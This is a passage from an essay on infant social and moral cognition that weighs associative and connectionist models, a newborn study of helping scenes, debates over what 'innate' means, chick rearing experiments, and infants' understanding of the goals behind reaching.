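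The account also can't easily explain a finding in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants* (Hamlin, 2014). By eight months, but not before, infants prefer a character who harms someone over one who helps, if the recipient has previously harmed others. Harming is the unpleasant event, so simple association predicts the opposite. Scarf and colleagues say their hypothesis can accommodate this result, but their paper doesn't explain how. Infants might like events that match, such as bad treatment for a character they already associate with something bad. To do this, they would have to track who did what to whom, which is much more complex than associating a shape with a bounce.

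### Networks that learn by association

Experiments that move or remove a bounce test what infants learn in a few minutes. But infants have also spent months before the experiment seeing some kinds of action go with smiles and others with tears, and they may like a helper at first sight because similar behaviour has gone with pleasant things before. Hamlin's gaze result is compatible with this, since a nine-month-old has often seen people look at a cup and then pick it up, and has often been given things it was looking at.

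Many researchers have used connectionist networks to find out what a learner could pick up from such experience. These programs are made of simple units joined by connections, which grow stronger or weaker as the program learns which features of its input occur together.

*Moral masters or moral apprentices?* (Benton and Lapan, 2022) offers a connectionist account of infants' social evaluation. Woo and Spelke cite it when discussing the idea that infants respond to how closely a helper's movements match those of the character it helps. A network could learn to detect this match without representing what anyone wants. Such learning could also lead an infant to expect more help from a character it associates with helping, without inferring that the character is kind.

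A later model shows how such networks learn and how much the modeller decides in advance. In *How infants learn about people and object causal action*, Benton (2023) asks how infants learn that one person can make another move without touching them, whereas an object normally has to be hit. In 1995, Spelke and two colleagues had found that seven-month-olds looked longer when one object set off another without touching it than when the two collided. When people replaced the objects, infants looked equally long at both events. The finding became evidence for core knowledge of agents and objects. Benton objects that these infants had already spent seven months watching people and things.

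Benton's network receives three kinds of information: an arbitrary code for each of the two individuals present, whether each has legs, and where along a short track something is moving. At each step it has to reproduce the description of the individuals and predict where the movement will be next. After each error, a standard procedure, backpropagation, adjusts the connections to reduce the error. All the information has to pass through 12 intermediate units, far fewer than the input has, so the network has to compress it by finding regularities. A copy of those units' previous state serves as a short-term memory.

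Before the test, the network went through 48 events 600 times, as a stand-in for an infant's experience. A person set another person moving without contact in 16 events, a person did so by contact in another 16, and an object did so by contact in the last 16. Benton then presented new people and objects and treated the size of the network's error as its looking time. The average error was 65.6 when an object set off another without contact and 51.4 when they touched, and the gap was smaller for people. The network reproduced the infants' pattern without built-in knowledge that people and objects move for different reasons.

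But the training events contained that regularity without exceptions. No object ever moved another without contact, every person had legs, and no object did. Infants see curtains stir and toys start up when someone presses a distant button. They also see tables with legs, and people whose legs are hidden behind tables. Benton acknowledges that more realistic simulations might give legs to some of the objects and remove them from some of the people. Such exceptions may make the infants' task harder than the network's, though infants also have far more than 48 events to learn from, which may make it easier.

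The modeller also did some of the perceptual work for the network, which never has to pick out two individuals from a changing scene, follow them or learn to attend to legs. Benton suggests that infants may have a few inherent biases, such as a tendency to look at faces and movement, that direct them to the right features, leaving them to learn the rest.

Anyone modelling the hill task would face the same choices and one more. Benton's network makes predictions that can be wrong, but it has no preferences. To get from prediction to a preference for the helper, the modeller has to decide which events count as good. If the bounce counts as good because infants enjoy lively movement, the model starts from a modest assumption that has nothing to do with morality. If another individual's success counts as good in itself, the modeller has built in much of what the network was supposed to learn.

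### Recognising friend and foe from movement

Other models address the first ability the hill task requires, telling helping from hindering. The best models of adults' judgments had inferred the goals that would make each agent's movements sensible. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) built a network, SocialGNN, that does not infer goals.

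People rated the two shapes in each of 500 short animations as friendly, neutral or adversarial. The shapes move around a simple environment with two objects. SocialGNN receives each frame as a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Each point represents a shape or an object and includes its position, speed, direction, size and a label marking it as an agent or an object. A link joins two points when the things they represent are touching. The network combines the graphs over time and then classifies the interaction.

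After training on 300 animations with people's ratings as the correct answers, SocialGNN matched people's ratings of 100 other animations almost as well as people agreed with one another. A network that received the same positions and speeds without the graph did worse, and it did not improve when Malik and Isik added a list of which things were touching. Organising the input by relations therefore seems to matter more than just including the information. Removing the links between agents and objects also lowered performance, even when the links between the two agents remained.

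SocialGNN also did better than a goal-inference model on these animations. The goal-inference model did better on another 100 animations with unfamiliar layouts and goals, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. This is roughly what you would expect if SocialGNN had learned what friendly behaviour usually looks like, while the other model could infer the purpose of an unfamiliar action.

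These results limit what Hamlin's gaze experiment can show. She takes the effect of the climber's eyes as evidence that infants understood its goal, but gaze direction is also a visual relation. When Malik and Isik applied SocialGNN to videos of real people, they replaced the links for touch with links for gaze, and the network recognised several kinds of social interaction without representing anyone's goals. An infant might similarly have learned to associate a push in the direction of someone's gaze with friendly scenes.

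*Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior* (Qin, 2025) isolates the contribution of the links by training one network on them alone, with no information about the individuals. People may still use goals, even though models can succeed with visual relations. Malik and Isik found that SocialGNN and the goal-inference model each explained part of the pattern in people's ratings that the other did not.

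In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 25 adults as they watched animations of this kind. Both models again helped to explain the responses, both in a region associated with perceiving interactions and in another associated with thinking about minds. In the first region, the match with SocialGNN peaked in the early to middle part of each ten-second video, while the match with goal inference built up more gradually. Adults may therefore recognise a familiar pattern first and work out the goals afterwards, but this doesn't show which ability infants acquire first.

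### What the modeller supplies

Benton describes the 2023 network as a proof of concept, and says that its success would suggest that innate knowledge may be unnecessary, though it would not disconfirm core knowledge. How strongly it suggests this depends on what the modeller supplied. SocialGNN starts with a scene already divided into separate things, a label for each agent and a format that makes relations prominent. Spelke thinks the core systems for objects and agents provide something similar. A nativist like Spelke could therefore accept SocialGNN as a model of what infants do with core knowledge.

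The moral core is in a different position, because neither network starts with a liking for helpers or a principle about how to treat others. SocialGNN gets its categories from people's ratings of 300 animations. Infants have no such ratings, though smiles, frowns and tones of voice might provide some of the same information. Even with the ratings, SocialGNN learns only to recognise friendliness. It would count against a claim that recognising friendly behaviour requires an innate moral sense, but it has no bearing on whether infants need one to prefer those who are friendly.

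Some of what a modeller enters by hand might be learnable. Malik and Isik point out that all of SocialGNN's inputs for the animations could be extracted from the images. If another network learned, without labels, to find agents and contacts in raw video from an infant's point of view, fewer things would have to be innate. Until then, the built-in features are assumptions of the learning account and need their own evidence.

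To show that infants learn the way a network does, a modeller has to predict something that nobody has yet observed in infants. Benton tried this by testing networks with less training, to predict how younger infants would respond, and by showing networks people with object parts and objects with people's parts. If infants responded to these mixtures as the network did, that would be evidence about how infants learn. For the hill task, an associative model should predict how many times infants must see a hinderer paired with a bounce before they prefer it, and whether they still prefer it when the climber looks uphill throughout.

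## Five-day-old newborns, and whether early onset shows innateness

A three-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours awake among other people. A preference for helpers in the first week of life would leave much less room for learning. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports that five-day-old babies look longer at one shape helping another than at one hindering another. Hamlin led the study with Alessandra Geraci of the University of Catania.

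### Ninety newborns

The researchers tested the babies at a hospital in Catania, Sicily, during their first check-up. All were healthy, full-term and four to seven days old. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen, while two animations looped side by side for up to a minute. The researchers then swapped the animations' positions and ran them again. Later, a coder who did not know which animation was on which side went through the video of the baby frame by frame and timed how long the baby had looked at each animation.

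The characters were faceless grey balls. In the first experiment, ball A twice moved a little way towards ball B and back, and B then set off towards A. In one animation B kept going until it was next to A, and in the other it stopped short and backed away. In the other two experiments, ball A started halfway up a simplified hill, twice edged upwards and slid back, and B then pushed it either to the top or to the bottom.

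In the first two experiments, half the newborns saw control versions in which ball B moved exactly as before but ball A never moved by itself. Adults who watched the animations almost always described the originals in social terms, such as helping or avoiding, and rarely described the control versions that way.

| Experiment | Ball A | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Newborns who looked longer at approach or helping |
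|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approach and avoidance | Moves by itself | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 1: control | Inert | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| 2: helping and hindering | Moves by itself | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 2: control | Inert | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| 3: repeat of helping and hindering | Moves by itself | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

If newborns had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur in about one in 32 experiments. Together, the two groups that saw helping and hindering split 28 to 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 840. The researchers also registered the third experiment in advance.

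### How far to trust the numbers

These groups are small, and 28 of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 62 and 88 percent. The exclusions are less of a worry. The researchers followed rules they had set beforehand when they dropped 27 babies, 17 of them for looking almost entirely at one side of the screen. In the first two experiments, the babies dropped for this reason came about equally from the social and control groups.

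Some of the published effect sizes are wrong. Geraci and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 5.17 for the first of the two trials in Experiment 2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, so 5.17 would be extraordinary. When each baby sees both animations, one can calculate d by dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of babies. With a t of 2.819 and 18 babies, d is 0.66. Another common formula, based on the spread of the looking times, gives about 1.25.

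The published figure may come from mistakenly dividing by standard errors instead of standard deviations, which would inflate 1.25 to roughly that size. The same mistake would account for the other three effect sizes reported for single trials. It doesn't affect the looking times or the main tests. The effects in the three social groups, calculated from t, are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.82, which are still large.

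In Experiment 2, almost all of the newborns' preference for helping came from the first trial, when they looked at helping for 27.5 seconds and at hindering for 12.8. In the second trial, they looked at helping for 18.1 seconds and at hindering for 17.2. Tiredness doesn't easily explain the drop, because in Experiment 3 the preference was about as strong in the second trial as in the first. The difference between the experiments may just be noise.

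In the first trial, the control group in Experiment 2 had the opposite preference, looking at the downward push for 22.8 seconds and at the upward push for 12.9. A downward push may be more eye-catching, in which case the newborns who favoured helping did so despite this. It may also be that a ten-second difference can easily arise by chance with 18 newborns, and if so, we should be less confident in the differences in the other groups too.

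Repeating the control condition would have helped to settle this. Geraci and colleagues planned to repeat it in Experiment 3, but they ran the social condition first, and Geraci then moved to another university and lost access to newborns. The claim that newborns prefer an upward push only when it helps someone therefore depends on one control group of 18 newborns.

All three experiments also used the same procedure in one hospital. The researchers told parents not to speak to or interact with their babies, but did not report covering the parents' eyes. A five-day-old cannot hold up its head, so a parent who found the helping scene more appealing might have turned the baby slightly towards it. Nothing suggests this happened, but another laboratory could easily rule it out.

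### What the newborns preferred

The newborns preferred one kind of event. They could not show a liking for either character, because the helper and the hinderer were identical grey balls and never appeared outside their scenes.

It is also unclear whether the newborns liked what they were looking at. Surprise doesn't obviously explain their looking, because five-day-olds probably have few expectations about balls on slopes. But people can be interested in something without approving of it, as when adults slow down to look at a car crash. *Kindness counts*, a news release from UBC Psychology, goes well beyond the data when it describes most babies as "rooting for the good guys".

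Geraci and colleagues themselves say that the newborns may have been responding to something social but not moral, such as how closely one ball's movements followed or matched the other's. A and B both move up the slope in the helping scene, but in the hindering scene A tries to go up while B comes down. The control versions remove both this difference and A's attempts to climb, so they can't show which of the two mattered.

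The authors also suggest that the preference may arise within the visual system. In adults, some visual areas of the brain respond to whether two figures face each other and whether they move together, and perhaps to whether one is helping the other. If a newborn's visual system already did some of this, the baby could tell the two scenes apart without inferring a goal for either ball. SocialGNN, the network that classified interactions without inferring goals, shows that this is possible in principle, although it needed training.

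Geraci and colleagues argue that their results strongly suggest these visual abilities are unlearned. The argument depends entirely on the newborns' age, because the adult brain studies cannot show whether the abilities were learned. Practised readers, for example, have a patch of visual cortex that responds to written words, even though they had to learn to read.

### Why newborns might succeed where older infants failed

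*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the 37-laboratory study, found no preference for helpers among infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. It would be odd for babies to be able to evaluate helpers in their first week but lose the ability by six months.

The most plausible explanation is that the tasks demand different things. An infant in the large replication had to watch the helper and hinderer in turn, remember which was which, recognise the on-screen characters as solid objects, and then reach for one. A newborn only had to look at whichever of two scenes held its attention, and both stayed in view throughout. The newborns' animations were also much simpler than the hill show, and each scene repeated about eight times a minute.

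If this is right, there is no contradiction, because babies could find helping more interesting to watch without coming to like helpers. But nativists who accept this explanation can no longer take the newborn result to show that babies evaluate individuals from birth, only that they have something from which such evaluation might develop. Researchers could test the explanation by showing the newborn animations to six-month-olds. If the task made the difference, these infants should look longer at the helping scene, even if they still reach for the helper and hinderer equally often.

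Looking may also be a better measure than reaching. In Woo and colleagues' online study, 22 of 24 eleven-month-olds looked longer at the consistent helper when choosing between characters after the events. Woo and colleagues point out that a reach is a single choice, whereas researchers can measure looking continuously for half a minute. Reaching also requires infants to be comfortable with an unfamiliar experimenter, and the large replication took place soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when infants may have been unusually wary of strangers.

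Lockdowns can't fully explain the null results, since Schlingloff and colleagues had published theirs, with fifteen-month-olds, by early 2020. Using reaching as the measure can't fully explain them either, because the striking results of 2007 also came from reaching. But something about laboratory testing may have changed. According to the notes for It's Innate's *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), a podcast episode about the newborn study, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in her laboratory, though not online.

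The preference might also come and go with age. *Early markers of atypical socio-moral development* (2025), an opinion article by Geraci and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which one shape kept approaching another that kept hitting it. Eight-month-olds looked longer at the approaching shape, but four-month-olds had no preference. Newborns' tendency to follow a face-like pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled one declines in the weeks after birth. If the preference for helping scenes fades in the same way, older infants may favour helpers for a different reason. In that case, we could learn little from the newborn result about whether the later preference is innate.

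Finally, the newborn result may be wrong. Chance is not a very good explanation for three positive results, one of them registered in advance, unless the team also ran experiments it did not report. A flaw common to all three is easier to imagine. The results of the 2007 experiment were also very unlikely to arise by chance, yet they did not replicate when 37 laboratories repeated it. The difference between the tasks seems to me the best explanation for the conflict, but confidence in the newborn result should stay moderate until an independent team has repeated both the social and the control conditions.

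### What a baby could have learned by its fifth day

If the result is right, many researchers would infer directly that the preference is innate. *How to grow a self*, an article on how infants come to represent themselves, makes the same inference about newborns' ability to detect faces and the movement of living things. The argument is that newborns cannot have learned these abilities, because a fetus sees almost nothing, so they must have inherited them genetically.

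Newborns might learn to prefer approach in the days since birth. Geraci and colleagues reply that five days are too few and the newborns' experiences too mixed. People do approach newborns and move away from them, but an approach may lead to a cuddle or to a needle in the heel. For the approach experiment, this reply is weaker than it seems, because a newborn feeds perhaps ten times a day. By its fifth day, someone has approached it with milk about 50 times and with a needle only a few times. If newborns can learn from such experience, they have had good reason to find approach attractive.

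Newborns learn quickly. A 2020 study cited by Geraci and colleagues found that two-day-olds could learn to tell a living thing's movement, which speeds up and slows down, from motion at a constant speed. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* measured brain activity in newborns between one and five days old as they watched faces playing peek-a-boo and machinery with moving cogs. Part of the cortex responded more to the faces, and this response was stronger in babies who were more hours old. Either maturation or learning could explain the difference, but it shows that a five-day-old's brain is not the same as a newborn's in its first hours.

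The authors' reply is much stronger for the helping experiments. A five-day-old baby has almost certainly never watched someone fail to get up a slope and then get a push. Hamlin adds, in UBC Psychology's release, that newborns sleep most of the time and see poorly beyond a short distance. Anyone who explains the result by learning has to say which experience taught the baby to prefer this scene and how that learning carried over from people to grey balls, and I don't know of a convincing proposal.

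Experience before birth is another possible source. Fetuses learn sounds and flavours, so researchers who study newborns' responses to voices, such as Silvestri, Polver and colleagues (2025) in *Newborns' attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices*, have to consider what the babies heard in the womb. A fetus can't see one thing help another, but it can feel its own arm move and its hand touch its face. According to *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, very young infants at first prefer things that move in perfect time with their own bodies. A baby who has felt its own movements go together for months might also like to watch two balls that move together, but this is speculation.

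The relevant experience can also be hard to guess. Newly hatched mallard ducklings approach a mallard mother's call rather than a chicken's, even if they have never heard either. This apparently instinctive preference depends on hearing ducklings peep before hatching, although a peep sounds quite unlike the mother's call. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb muted ducklings inside the egg and kept them apart from other eggs. After hatching, they did not reliably prefer the mallard call.

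A preference can appear very early and still depend on experience. A trait can also appear late without being learned, as beards do, and as the avoidance of drops did in Gibson's cats. But nativists who rely on this can't count a preference at five days as evidence for innateness and treat its absence at ten months as irrelevant. If innate capacities tend to appear early, then failing to find one early is at least some evidence against innateness.

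### Innate in which sense?

Gottlieb's ducklings needed experience to prefer the mallard call, but nothing they heard contained information about what a mallard mother sounds like. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a preference innate, and the newborn result would have to show different things under their different definitions to count as evidence of innateness.

The philosopher Richard Samuels treats innate traits as *psychologically primitive*, meaning that psychology cannot explain how people acquire them and the explanation must come from biology. Learning is a psychological process, so learned traits are not innate on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* describes this kind of view as placing innate traits outside the domain of psychology. Samuels adds that an innate trait must arise in normal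 development. Otherwise, knowledge of Latin gained by taking a pill would count as innate.

Psychologists who want a working definition often use a simpler version of this idea. *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, for instance, follows Samuels in defining innateness as a tendency to emerge spontaneously, without relying on learning. The newborn result is most informative about innateness in this sense, because it makes learning less likely.

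Other definitions concern how reliably a trait develops. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the idea that innate traits are *canalised*, meaning that development arrives at the same result across a range of environments. The study of five-day-olds provides little evidence about this, because all 90 had Italian parents and were born in similar circumstances. It could not show whether babies elsewhere, or babies with a very different first week, would have the same preference. A learned trait might also be canalised if every normal environment teaches it, just as almost everyone learns that unsupported objects fall.

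Paul Griffiths, another philosopher, thinks science would do better without the word "innate". He argues that people use it to conflate three ideas: that a trait is typical of the species, hard to change, and part of how the creature is meant to turn out. They then infer one from another. A reader who learns that newborns look longer at helping may conclude that all humans do, that upbringing will not change it, and that we evolved to be good, though the experiment tested none of these.

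Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, reviewed many proposed definitions of innateness and found none entirely satisfactory. They argue that researchers should have checked whether the properties associated with innateness go together, instead of assuming that they do. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* gives an example of a mistake this assumption causes. Natural selection can favour a trait that animals learn, so long as they reliably have the chance to learn it, yet people infer that if a trait is an adaptation, it must be innate and its development therefore cannot depend on learning.

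A preference for helping scenes could be unlearned without being an adaptation for choosing cooperative partners. This matters for the moral core because Geraci and colleagues connect their result with theories of how human cooperation evolved. The preference might be a side effect of a visual system that favours coordinated movement, which is useful for many other reasons. Conversely, infants could have evolved a strong interest in people but still have to learn who is worth approaching.

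Dropping the word "innate" seems unnecessary. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* notes that disputes about nativism often proceed without a clear definition. The remedy is to give one, and "not acquired through learning" is clear enough to investigate, as long as researchers use "innate" only in that sense.

### Chicks hatched in the dark

With chicks, researchers can control experience directly. They hatch the eggs in darkness and keep the chicks there until the test, so the first things the chicks see are in the experiment. A chick can walk within hours of hatching, so it can show what it prefers by walking toward it.

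Chicks have several social preferences that they cannot have learned by looking. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005), chicks first seeing moving points of light, placed as if on an animal's body, approached the displays that moved like a living animal. In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019), chicks without visual experience preferred an intact stuffed hen, and also preferred a stuffed chick to a scrambled one. Geraci and colleagues cite a further study in which female chicks preferred two figures facing each other to two standing back to back. This last preference is the closest to social evaluation because it concerns the relation between two others.

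None of these experiments shows that chicks care how one individual treats another. *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. For 90 minutes, chicks one to two days old watched a video in which one coloured square repeatedly hit another that kept approaching it. After a rest in the dark, each chick could walk towards either square. In a control video, the squares hit each other equally often. The journal had approved the plan in advance, and the final sample of 214 chicks was far larger than those in most infant studies.

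The planned analysis found no sign that chicks who had seen the one-sided attacks preferred the victim more than control chicks did, and no difference between males and females. In a later, unplanned analysis, the researchers found a preference for the victim when it appeared on the right of the screen but not on the left. They suggest this may reflect the different roles of the two halves of a chick's brain. They may be right, but researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them.

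Later papers with Geraci as an author describe this result too favourably. The newborn paper says that female chicks "may avoid" an aggressor more than its victim, although the chick study found no effect of sex. *Early markers of atypical socio-moral development* goes further and states that newborn chicks preferred the approaching shape and showed they could identify the best cooperative partner. De Roni and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm an innate component.

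The null result doesn't show that chicks lack the ability either. The analysis excluded about half of the 421 chicks tested, mostly because they never left the starting corner, and the squares bumping into each other did not look much like chickens pecking. Rearing in darkness may also do harm, as De Roni and colleagues cite evidence that chicks hatched in the dark are worse at some kinds of reasoning than chicks hatched in the light. An animal that fails after being reared in the dark may have needed to learn the skill, or it may have needed light for its brain to develop normally.

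Controlled rearing would harm a human infant, but with animals it lets researchers choose both what the animal experiences and what it misses. Researchers could raise some chicks with shapes that help one another and other chicks with shapes that attack one another, then test whether the two groups prefer different characters. Even a clear result would apply only indirectly to people, since the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago.

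Chicks are perhaps most useful for showing how an unlearned preference can work with learning. The chicks that Vallortigara and colleagues tested approached the movement of a cat as readily as that of a hen, so their preference is hardly knowledge of which animals are friendly. But the first large moving animal a chick sees in a farmyard is normally its mother, and the preference keeps it looking at her while it learns what she in particular looks like, a process called imprinting.

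The newborns' preference might work in a similar way. A baby that finds coordinated, friendly interactions more interesting will watch more of them, and so have more chances to learn how people behave when they help and what usually follows. Its later liking for helpers would then be learned, but an innate preference would have influenced what it watched and learned from. This is compatible with most learning accounts, which already include an initial interest in faces, voices or movement. To find out whether the early preference leads to the later one, researchers would need to follow the same babies from their first week to eleven months and see whether those who looked longest at helping as newborns were the ones who later favoured helpers.

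## How infants read goals, and what their own actions teach them

An infant might tell the helper from the hinderer from visual cues alone, much as SocialGNN classifies its animations, but to see one of them as helping, the infant has to recognise what the climber is trying to do.

Infants seem able to read the goals of some actions well before their first birthday, and psychologists disagree about how. Many have thought that infants learn what actions are for by acting themselves, so that a baby who has never grasped a toy sees someone else's grasp as mere movement. Others think that infants expect actions to have goals before they can do much themselves, and learn from experience which goals people tend to have.

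### Actions as means to an end

The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose that infants take a *teleological stance*, interpreting an action as a means to an end. On their account, if an action is an efficient way to bring about a state, given the obstacles in the way, the infant treats that state as the goal. The infant can then predict what the agent will do when the obstacles change.

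This requires little insight into minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Only the second mentions a desire. Gergely and Csibra argue that infants begin with explanations of the first kind and later extend them to include desires. If so, an infant could recognise that the climber is heading for the hilltop without any idea that it has wishes.

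Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) reported the classic experiment in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block and came to rest beside a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block. In the new showings, the small circle either went straight to the large one or jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. The infants looked longer at the jump.

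Infants often look longer at what is new, but in the 1995 experiment they looked longer at a jump they had already seen many times, once it no longer made sense. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled earlier looking-time studies and found that how new an event looks and how new it is conceptually have separate effects. In the 1995 experiment these effects opposed each other, because the jump looked familiar but was conceptually new.

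A control group saw the same jumps with the block behind the small circle, where it was not in the way. These infants later looked about equally at the jump and the straight path, so infants do not just enjoy watching jumps. Infants seem to have expected a direct approach only when the circle had earlier jumped to get past the block.

Twelve-month-olds have never jumped over anything, and the circles had no limbs, so the infants are unlikely to have recognised the movement from their own. By 1998, Gergely and Csibra had similar evidence from nine-month-olds. But even nine-month-olds could have learned the expectation by watching people walk around furniture. To find out where it comes from, researchers needed younger infants and a more familiar action.

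### Reaching for a toy

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as directed at a goal. Infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball. The experimenter then swapped the toys, and the actor reached either for the bear in its new place or for the ball in the bear's old place. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though her hand followed its old path. Woodward concluded that they had seen the earlier reaches as directed at the bear. In a follow-up, the actor instead let the back of her hand drop onto the toy, and infants of five and nine months did not distinguish between the two events.

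Three-month-olds do not normally pass this test. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, 2005), 16 of them looked at the reach for the new toy for 53.9 seconds and at the reach to the new place for 47.1 seconds, a difference well within chance. Infants start to reach for and grasp objects at about four or five months, so they begin to understand reaching at roughly the age when they begin to do it.

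One explanation is that we understand an action by reactivating the motor plan we would use to perform it. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", brain cells that respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and some researchers think a similar system lets people recognise goals. An infant with no motor plan for grasping would then have nothing to reactivate. But much else changes between three and six months, so the matching ages are only weak evidence for this explanation.

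### Three minutes in sticky mittens

A three-month-old can swipe at a toy but cannot pick it up. Sommerville and colleagues therefore gave infants mittens with Velcro on the palms, and toys with matching Velcro that stuck to the mittens. Thirty infants each spent 200 seconds batting at a small bear and ball. Half did this before watching Woodward's reaching scene, and half did it afterwards. The actor in the scene wore a similar mitten and reached for larger versions of the same toys.

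Of the 15 infants who used the mittens first, 11 looked longer when the actor reached for the new toy than when she reached to the new place, compared with only 4 of the 15 who watched first. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 37 experiments. The comparison is fair because all the infants had the same two experiences and only the order differed.

Among the infants who used the mittens first, the effect was larger in those who had spent more of their time touching a toy while looking at it (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect). How long they had looked at the toys overall made no reliable difference. Sommerville and colleagues took this as a sign that acting on the toys mattered more than seeing them. With so few infants, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to above 0.8.

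The result also depends a good deal on the infants who watched first, most of whom showed the opposite pattern. A split of 11 to 4 is unremarkable by itself, since chance would produce one at least that uneven about one time in eight. The trained infants' average looking times did differ reliably, but the study needed replication.

### What the mittens could not have taught

The mittens might have taught infants that actions have goals, or they might have taught them something about hands and toys that the infants combined with an understanding of goals they already had. To distinguish these possibilities, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, trained three-month-olds with the mittens at a table with nothing between the infant and the toy. They then tested the infants on a person reaching over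 a barrier, which the training had not covered.

The test followed the design of the 1995 experiment. The infants watched an actor reach in an arch over a barrier to fetch a ball. With the barrier gone, the actor reached either straight for the ball or in the same arch as before. Twenty infants had worn Velcro mittens, twenty had worn mittens without Velcro, and twenty had no training. Only the Velcro group looked longer at the unnecessary arch than at the straight reach.

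The trained infants may have looked longer at the arched reach only because it differed from their own straight swipes. To check, Skerry and colleagues trained another 52 infants with the Velcro mittens. Half then saw the barrier in the actor's way, and half saw it on the far side of the ball. Only those who had seen the barrier in the way looked longer at the arched reach afterwards, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

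None of these infants had to get around an obstacle during training, so the training can hardly have taught them that people take the shortest path available. Skerry and colleagues conclude that the infants already had this expectation but could not apply it because they could not tell what the actor's goal was. The infants may have learned from the mittens that a hand can carry away an object it touches, or become more likely to think of objects as things people reach for. The result also counts against the simplest version of the mirror-neuron account, because the infants' own reaches differed from the reach they understood.

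### Infants without training

If training with the mittens only teaches infants a fact they lack, untrained infants should succeed when the scene makes that fact obvious. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had received no training. In the key scene, the actor reached over the barrier and touched the ball, which immediately lit up and made a soft sound.

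With the barrier gone, the infants looked at the arched reach for 15.4 seconds and at the direct one for 12.4. When the barrier had stood beyond the ball, so that the arch had never been necessary, the times were 8.8 and 10.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues then changed the original scene so that the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later, and the preference for the arched reach disappeared. They preregistered a replication of the contact and gap versions with 52 new infants and found the same pattern. Infants looked at the arched reach for 12.2 seconds and the direct one for 7.8 when the hand touched the ball, and for 11.4 and 12.9 seconds when it stopped short.

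In their view, a person picking up a ball puzzles three-month-olds, who don't understand how a hand gripping a ball from above can hold it up. Velcro makes this a simple case of one thing affecting another on contact. Liu and colleagues also compared the versions in which the actor picked up the ball, and found that untrained infants distinguished the two reaches better when they could see more of the hand. They did worst when the actor wore a mitten, as the actor had in the earlier studies, so those studies may have underestimated what untrained infants understand.

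In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) offer a different reason why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. In the first part of the test, the actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place. An adult assumes that she wants the toy, but she might want to touch that spot. An infant who doesn't assume either goal is more likely would be right to look equally long at both outcomes.

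To test this, the researchers changed the first part to favour one interpretation. In every version, the toys changed colour and a bell rang when the actor's hand touched them.

| What infants saw first | Infants | Looking at reach for a different toy | Looking at reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same toy, same place | 20 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Same toy, two places | 24 | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
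| Two toys, same place | 24 | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Two toys, same place; actor later moved | 24 | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| Same toy, two places; hand fell limply | 24 | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

Infants who could not yet reach learned whether this particular actor was after a toy or a place by watching at most 14 reaches. In the fourth version, the actor sat somewhere new during the test, so the infants could not have relied on the path of the hand.

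The last row matters most for whether the infants were thinking about goals at all. If they had learned only that the bear goes with the bell, a limp hand should have worked as well as a reaching one. But the limp hand differed from the reaching one in three ways: the actor looked away, the arm dropped under its own weight, and the back of the hand made contact. Woo and colleagues acknowledge they cannot say which of these mattered. Infants could have learned from watching people that interesting things tend to happen when someone looks at an object and puts a palm on it, and so paid less attention to other kinds of contact. Also, the first experiment took place in the laboratory and the rest over Zoom, and its result differed only narrowly from that of the second.

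### Has the mittens effect held up?

The original finding has held up better than the preference for helpers. In two studies published in 2014, Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward again found that three-month-olds who had used the mittens saw an actor's reaches as directed at a toy, while infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens did not. But the effect disappeared when the actor reached for toys the infants had not handled.

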